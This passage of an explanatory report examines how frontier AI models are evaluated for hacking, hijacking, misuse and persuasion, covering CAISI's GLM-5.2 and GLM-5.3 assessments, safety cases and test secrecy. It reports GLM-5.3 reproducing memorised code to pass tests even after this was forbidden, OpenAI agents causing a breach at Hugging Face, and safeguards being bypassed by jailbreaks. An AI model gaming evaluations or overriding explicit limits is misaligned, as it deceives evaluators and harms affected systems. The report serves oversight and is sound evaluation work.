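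VulnCheck calls the result a staggering failure. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives another reason for the rise, which is that many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's own, so the rise is weak evidence for VulnCheck's explanation.

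The ledger also leaves out flaws Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Anthropic says one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times as many patches as usual. Outsiders have no full count of such fixes, so the public figures probably understate the programme's benefit.

Even on Anthropic's figures, people cannot check and fix flaws nearly as fast as models find them. Anyone relying on a model's high score for finding flaws would therefore overestimate how much safer software will become in the short term.

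Anthropic accepts that different models increasingly find the same flaws. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers have to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes it. From January 2027, they will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. This makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. But if maintainers can't keep up, attackers will learn the details of flaws that nobody has fixed. Anthropic plans to send a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and to allow more time for software that is hard to update.

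### Reports of AI in real attacks

Reports of misuse are the most direct evidence that people use models to cause harm. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes real incidents, including semi-autonomous cyberattacks by state-level actors, whereas the previous edition mostly discussed hypothetical ones. Garrity describes attackers who broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, and stole credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Such credentials could let an attacker use a model without paying or passing the developer's checks.

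These reports prove that misuse happens, but they can't show how common it is. A developer can watch its own service but not a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer. Skilled attackers are harder to catch than careless ones, and investigators who find a malicious program may be unable to tell whether its author used AI. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons both to look vigilant and to avoid looking dangerous.

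Suppose 50 attackers use a closed model, and its developer catches 20% of them. Another 50 use open-weight models, and investigators recognise the use of AI in 2% of those cases. Public reports would then describe ten attackers who used the closed model and one who used an open-weight model, although the two groups are the same size.

Success stories have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but does not say how many frauds the model missed.

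### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

A test could also mislead about persuasion, even if researchers measured the same outcome in the test and in real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot in a test moves opinion on an economic policy by 20 percentage points. In everyday use, the chatbot covertly argues for the same position whenever the policy comes up, but after eight weeks opinion has moved by 1 point.

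An official who predicted the covert campaign's effect from the result of the open conversation would overestimate it twentyfold. Such a gap could arise because people who use a chatbot for other things may spend little time on the policy.

The smaller effect could still matter more if it reached more people. Suppose the chatbot has 10 million users and 2% of them would agree to a political conversation. If each percentage point means one person in 100 changes sides, the open conversations would persuade 40,000 people and the covert campaign 100,000. A persuasion test measures the effect on each person but not the size of the audience, which depends on who controls the chatbot.

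### Work that passes the tests and work that people accept

Tests of software work can also overstate a model's usefulness. Maintainers who reviewed older models' fixes for METR would have rejected many that had passed the SWE-bench tests.

Newer evidence on bug reports suggests that maintainers still reject much of what AI tools send them. In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends its findings to open-source projects without human review. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. The security firms that review Anthropic's other findings confirmed 94% of them. The two rates are not directly comparable, because curl is an unusually well-checked project and Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix.

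Whether a tool saves time depends on how much of its work people accept. Suppose a maintainer spends 20 minutes reviewing each of 100 AI-written changes, and each accepted change saves an hour. If the maintainer accepts 80, the net saving is about 47 hours. If 80 pass the tests but only 30 are good enough to accept, the maintainer loses more than three hours.

Princeton University researchers say that most agents can't predict which tasks they will get wrong, so people have to check all their work. They suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but too low for one that works alone.

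### What field testing found

Evaluators can get closer to real use by watching people use a product. NIST tried this in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which tested AI applications in three ways. In model testing, NIST sent an application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task, such as planning a trip.

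NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk of invalid or unreliable answers:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

In model tests with fixed prompts, the travel planner and the TV guide looked safer than they were when people used them, and the meal planner looked riskier. The field scores include users' own opinions, which the model tests could not, but the differences go in the same direction for all three applications when only the ratings by NIST's annotators are counted.

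The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference. The TV guide was tested with only three prompts, which could easily miss problems that people would run into. The meal planner was tested with eight, all in a conversation about hamburgers and hot dogs, with demands such as catering for a coeliac patient and serving food "the more raw, the better". Few ordinary users would ask for all of that. Three applications are too few to show whether fixed prompts usually overestimate or underestimate the problems users have, but these scores show that both can happen.

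Field tests are harder to score because people ask unpredictable things. In the first round of ratings, across the pilot's three kinds of test, annotators were asked whether an application had broken its rules. They answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

### Monitoring after release

A field test lasts a short time, while a product may stay in use for years and change with every update. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report known as AI 800-4, draw on three workshops and 87 papers to describe what organisations should watch after release. They sort monitoring into six categories. A hospital that uses an agent to sort its email might apply them like this:

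| Category | What the hospital could check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still sort messages correctly after an update? |
| Operations | Is it available and fast enough at busy times? |
| Human factors | Do staff notice its mistakes, or do they trust it too much? |
| Security | Has anyone tried to hijack it through a message? |
| Compliance | Does it handle patients' data as the law requires? |
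| Large-scale impacts | Are patients better off overall? |

The report mostly describes unsolved problems. Workshop participants said there were no agreed standards for monitoring and it was often unclear what to measure. The right measures depend on the use, so a hospital and a bank can't simply share a tool. Detailed records make faults easier to trace but expose more private information. People can't read everything a busy system produces, and automated monitors also make errors.

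Often nobody has all the relevant information. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and those customers may know little about its training. Some employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. The developer of an open-weight model may have no records of its use when people run it on their own computers.

Sharing information about incidents could fill some of these gaps, but each public database uses its own criteria for what to include. One participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a strange failure at a famous company is more likely to be recorded than a common one at a small clinic. The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where anonymous, structured reporting has greatly improved safety. A similar system for AI would suit accidents and near-misses, which honest users have reason to report, but it would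 reveal much less about deliberate misuse because attackers have no incentive to report themselves.

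## Reading the capability and security results together

Monitoring takes months, but officials and buyers often have to decide what to do about a new model within weeks of its release, when they have little more than test results. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a useful example because it covers general ability, hacking, hijacking and misuse. Z.ai had published its own results only for general ability.

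### What each result adds

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released six months earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, at about half the cost. CAISI's scores suggest that whether it matches them depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was within five points of both American models on every science and mathematics test, but 19 and 36 points behind them at rewriting programs in another language. A buyer could reasonably choose GLM-5.2 for help with scientific questions, but should probably pay more for one of the American models to convert old software.

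In hacking, GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Officials can infer that since June anyone has been able to download a model about as good at hacking as the one Anthropic was selling in February.

The hijacking results matter most to buyers. None of the 31 public attacks worked, so attackers reusing published attacks are a fairly small worry. But CAISI's automated search for tailored attacks had more success against GLM-5.2 than against the American models. A company whose agent reads email from strangers should therefore limit what the agent can do without approval, or choose a more resistant model.

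GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the best public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits. Unlike the requests, the exploit tasks didn't mention a malicious purpose. A competent attacker wouldn't mention one either, so the exploit tasks are a better guide to what such an attacker would get. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 26%, but an attacker could get around occasional refusals by trying again.

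Defenders also need to write exploits, so helping with them is not purely a fault in a model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. This shows that its biology safeguards are weaker than those of the American models, but it doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do.

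### Conclusions that need both kinds of result

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, but these scores alone don't settle which model is more useful to a criminal who writes exploits. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 without the system-level safeguards that the public version has. If those safeguards stopped nine out of ten of the criminal's runs (an invented figure) before the model made any progress, Opus 4.8's average score would fall to 3.8%. GLM-5.2 would then be more useful to the criminal, with a score more than five times as high.

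The security result alone is just as misleading, because it can overstate the danger. GLM-5.2 never refused to write an exploit, but it mostly could not finish the attacks it attempted. When UK AISI and CAISI tested it later in July, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws.

The assessment gives officials only part of the information they would need about biology. As in its hacking tests, CAISI did not score whether the model's biology answers were correct. Many of the details may well be right, since GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of general science. But none of the tests measured skill at the steps of making a weapon. An official worried about that should ask for an uplift study before concluding whether the model is dangerous.

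A buyer also needs both capability and security results because a more capable agent can do more for whoever hijacks it, and buyers tend to give capable agents wider permissions. A hijacked agent that can only sort messages can lose or misfile them, while one that can move files and run programs can give an attacker control of a computer.

### Four combinations

With a single threat in mind, such as hacking by members of the public, a decision-maker can place a model in one of four groups:

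| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | Offer it to the public, but keep searching for new jailbreaks | Give access only to vetted defenders |
| Low capability | Offer it to the public, and check that refusals do not hinder honest users | Misuse adds little harm, but limit the agent's permissions in case someone hijacks it |

Anthropic's release of two versions of one model follows the top row. The public gets Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, the same model with those safeguards removed (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). Because the two versions have the same underlying ability, a capability score alone could not justify treating them differently.

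A combined score would hide the differences between these groups. Suppose model A completes 90% of dangerous tasks and attackers get past its safeguards 10% of the time, while for model B the figures are 10% and 90%. Averaging the two figures gives both models 50%. Multiplying them makes more sense, because an attacker has to get past the safeguards and then succeed at the task, but both models still score 9%.

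Suppose someone posts a new jailbreak that works on A 90% of the time. A's score rises to 81%, though its developer has changed nothing. Even if B lost all its safeguards, its score could not exceed 10% unless its abilities improved. An official who saw only the combined scores beforehand would have had no reason to watch A more closely than B.

Models with similar general capability scores can still differ in ways that matter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 effectively tied with Kimi K3 on a general index of intelligence tests. But on ExploitBench, Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4%, while UK AISI and CAISI had scored Kimi K3 at 32%. The gap is approximate because the scores come from different testers, but it is too large to ignore.

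### What changes when anyone can download the model

For an open-weight model, misuse results give only a lower bound on the risk, because users can remove the model's refusals. Once one person posts the altered weights, others can use them without special skill. Officials worried about misuse should therefore place a capable open-weight model in the top right of the table, whatever its score on a jailbreak test.

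The hijacking results are still useful but harder to act on. If someone finds a new attack on a closed model, the developer can change the model for all its customers at once. Z.ai can publish an improved version of GLM, but each company has to install it.

The capability result would be a lower bound even with better prompts and larger token budgets, because people who have the weights can train the model further. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the newer model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. The newer model's scores on exploitation tests were more than double those of GLM-5.2. Z.ai has expertise, computers and training tasks that most criminals lack, so this does not mean that anyone could have done the same with GLM-5.2. A well-funded government might be able to, and its officials would have no reason to announce it.

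Open weights also help defenders. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't choose who gets them. This is a serious argument, because a company can withdraw access to a closed model, and its filters may block a defender during an attack. Its weight depends on whether defenders can fix flaws as fast as attackers can exploit them, and the backlog in Anthropic's search of open-source software suggests that many can't.

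### Safety cases

A decision-maker with ten test results still needs a way to turn them into a decision. A safety case does this with a written argument that starts with a specific claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

Take the earlier example of a developer that wants to offer a model to the public without enabling unskilled people to break into small companies' networks. It could argue that the model is not capable enough, citing cyber ranges and a study with volunteers. Or it could accept that the model is capable and argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse. The second argument might depend on three claims:

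1. The filters stop the jailbreaks that people can find today.
2. Staff will find and block new jailbreaks before many people use them.
3. People whose accounts the developer has closed cannot easily return.

If reviewers are 90% confident in each of the three claims, assuming the earlier ones are true, they should be only about 73% confident in the whole argument (0.9³). A test of the filters supports only the first claim. Writing out the argument shows that the developer also needs evidence on how quickly its staff respond and how well it keeps out banned users.

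A developer that plans to publish the weights can't use the second argument, because it can't keep filters in place or close accounts. It has to show either that the model is not capable enough or that people could already do as much with other models. Showing that other models could do as much would have been hard for GLM-5.2, since CAISI judged that it probably had the greatest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release.

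OpenAI has moved towards safety cases in stages. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal group of senior staff reads both, judges how much risk remains and advises on whether to deploy the model. The company's leaders can reject that advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

In September 2026, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. It said they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models can develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

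The rules OpenAI announced on 18 November require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it is released to the public. The evidence needed depends on the stage. During research, the main question is whether the sandbox will contain the model. Before staff use the model, reviewers need to know how it behaves and whether monitoring would catch misconduct. Before a public release, they also need evidence that the safeguards can withstand misuse by very large numbers of people.

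Reviewing models before staff use them is better than reviewing them only before release, because the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. But OpenAI still builds the model, writes the safety case and approves it. A developer can write a persuasive argument for a conclusion it wants, and people inside the company may be slow to challenge it. A safety case is therefore much stronger evidence if outsiders can see it and try to refute it.

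### How long a result stays valid

A single validity period would not suit every result, partly because reassuring results become outdated sooner than alarming ones. A model that completes an attack will still be able to complete it next year, but one that fails may succeed next week with a better scaffold or a larger budget. A search that finds no jailbreak is likewise good evidence only until someone thinks of a new one, while a jailbreak that works remains good evidence until the developer changes something.

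What evaluators need to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What evaluators need to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | All the capability and security tests |
| A better scaffold or a larger budget becomes available | Capability tests the model failed, and hijacking tests with the new scaffold |
| The developer changes a filter | Misuse tests, including refusals of legitimate requests |
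| A user gives the agent new tools or permissions | Hijacking tests of the whole product |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Security tests, even though the model is the same |
| Someone releases a stronger open-weight model | Comparisons of what the model adds to existing tools |

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if connecting the model to other software increases the risk. The second requirement is more important because a model can change a lot in six months.

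Z.ai's models show how much hacking ability can change between versions. The company released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. The two models had the same base and nearly the same name, but a reader who relied on the July assessment of GLM-5.2 would have badly misjudged the new model's hacking ability. Even Z.ai, which had trained the new model on hacking tasks, wrote that this ability had developed faster than it expected.

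Comparisons with other models can go out of date even sooner. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, a day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. The scores for GLM-5.2 were still valid, but an official who wanted to know how capable a model criminals could soon download already needed a newer report. CAISI had claimed only that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model "when it was released".

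### Holding back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Only selected organisations got access, through Project Glasswing.

The decision was based mainly on capability. According to Fasano and colleagues, Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, so the restriction was meant to give defenders a head start.

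The head start lasted nearly five months, if it ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. That is consistent with UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Z.ai's score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have used different settings.

Glasswing's users found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, so delaying the release was worthwhile. But because fixing flaws is much slower than finding them, a delay is most useful if the developer also pays for people to check the model's findings and fix the flaws.

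On the evidence available in April, Anthropic was probably right to restrict the model. A public release would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day, and defenders need longer to install a fix than attackers need to run an exploit. The best argument against the restriction is that Anthropic chose who would be protected first. Large companies could search their own products for flaws, while a small software project without access had to wait for someone else to report its flaws.

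### Delaying GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed publishing its weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime it gave selected partners access, and it planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

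Z.ai's own results gave good reason for caution, although how close GLM-5.3 came to Anthropic's Mythos 5 depended on the test:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws and confirming that they are real) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

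The models look equal at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 was well ahead at exploiting them and gained more from extra time. GLM-5.3 may also owe some of its success at finding flaws to memorised code. Irregular, the security company, planted flaws in open-source code and examined how GLM-5.3 found them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. In a separate test, the model kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular had forbidden it. It might therefore do worse on a company's private code, which it has never seen.

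Outside evidence about GLM-5.3 came after its weights were public. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking in an assessment published on 17 September. Later that month, Anthropic found that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards. In October, Irregular reported that the model had refused none of 13 simulated attacks and had completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

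The capability and security results together put GLM-5.3 in the group of models whose access should be restricted, but by then Z.ai could not restrict it. The company had acknowledged in August that it could not control how people would modify or use the model after release.

CAISI had needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, so a two-week delay was too short for a similar outside assessment, even if Z.ai had invited one. A month's delay, with outside testers given access at the start, would have let Z.ai see their results while it could still change its mind. With that delay, Z.ai would also have lost customers if a competitor had released a similar model first.

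### Who tests, and who sees the results

The organisations that tested GLM-5.3 did not need Z.ai's permission, because they could download the weights. Testers of a closed American model need the developer's cooperation, especially to switch off its filters. Under the executive order of June 2026, a developer can choose not to take part, and the public may never know. Defenders of voluntary access can argue that developers who choose to cooperate will share more than a law could easily compel, such as unreleased versions and their engineers' advice.

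This difference also affects what gets published. The models in the 2026 assessments on NIST's list (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) are all Chinese. One possible reason is that CAISI can test and write about an open-weight model without asking its developer. The reason may also be political, since published findings about Chinese open-weight models could help the Trump administration argue for regulating open-source models. Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be considering ways to do this, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had used the 2025 results on DeepSeek to argue that American AI dominates.

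The GLM-5.2 assessment does not look like propaganda, since CAISI reported that the model was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models and that jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Other testers have reached similar results. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, which matches Z.ai's own claim.

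Even fair tests can give a lopsided picture if the government publishes results for only one country's models. CAISI tells readers how easily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions, but it gives American results mostly as a comparison. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which would make this worse. Assessments of Chinese models had come out as late as September, so outsiders can't tell whether the centre has stopped publishing them for good or had none ready.

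The White House has not published its framework for testing frontier models, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. The government released 132 pages in September, nearly all of them redacted, Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer in the case, argues that secret criteria invite corruption and abuse of power, and lead to mistakes that openness could have prevented.

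There are good reasons for secrecy besides keeping test questions out of training data. If officials published an exact threshold, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could also help criminals until someone fixed the flaw. Companies may share more about unreleased models if they trust officials to keep the information confidential.

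These reasons support keeping questions, exact scores and working attacks private. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the rules of the process, such as who makes the decision, how a developer can appeal and what an organisation must do to qualify for early access. CAISI has shown that partial openness is possible. For GLM-5.2, it published scores, token budgets and a description of each benchmark, but kept its malicious requests private.

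The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check secret tests without publishing them. It argues that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake while the NSA both sets and applies the standard. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models instead. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

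This would be a clear improvement, though it would take some time and money. It would protect the tests more from developers' influence than from the government's, because the Defense Department would choose the centres and the NSA is part of that department. Someone worried about political pressure would also want the results to be available to a body that answers to Congress or the courts.

Developers are also experimenting with outside checks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to examine its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Embedded assessors can see far more than outsiders who only send prompts to a model, so they are better placed to challenge a safety case.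 But they depend on OpenAI for access, which makes them less independent than the people who downloaded GLM-5.3 and published what they found.
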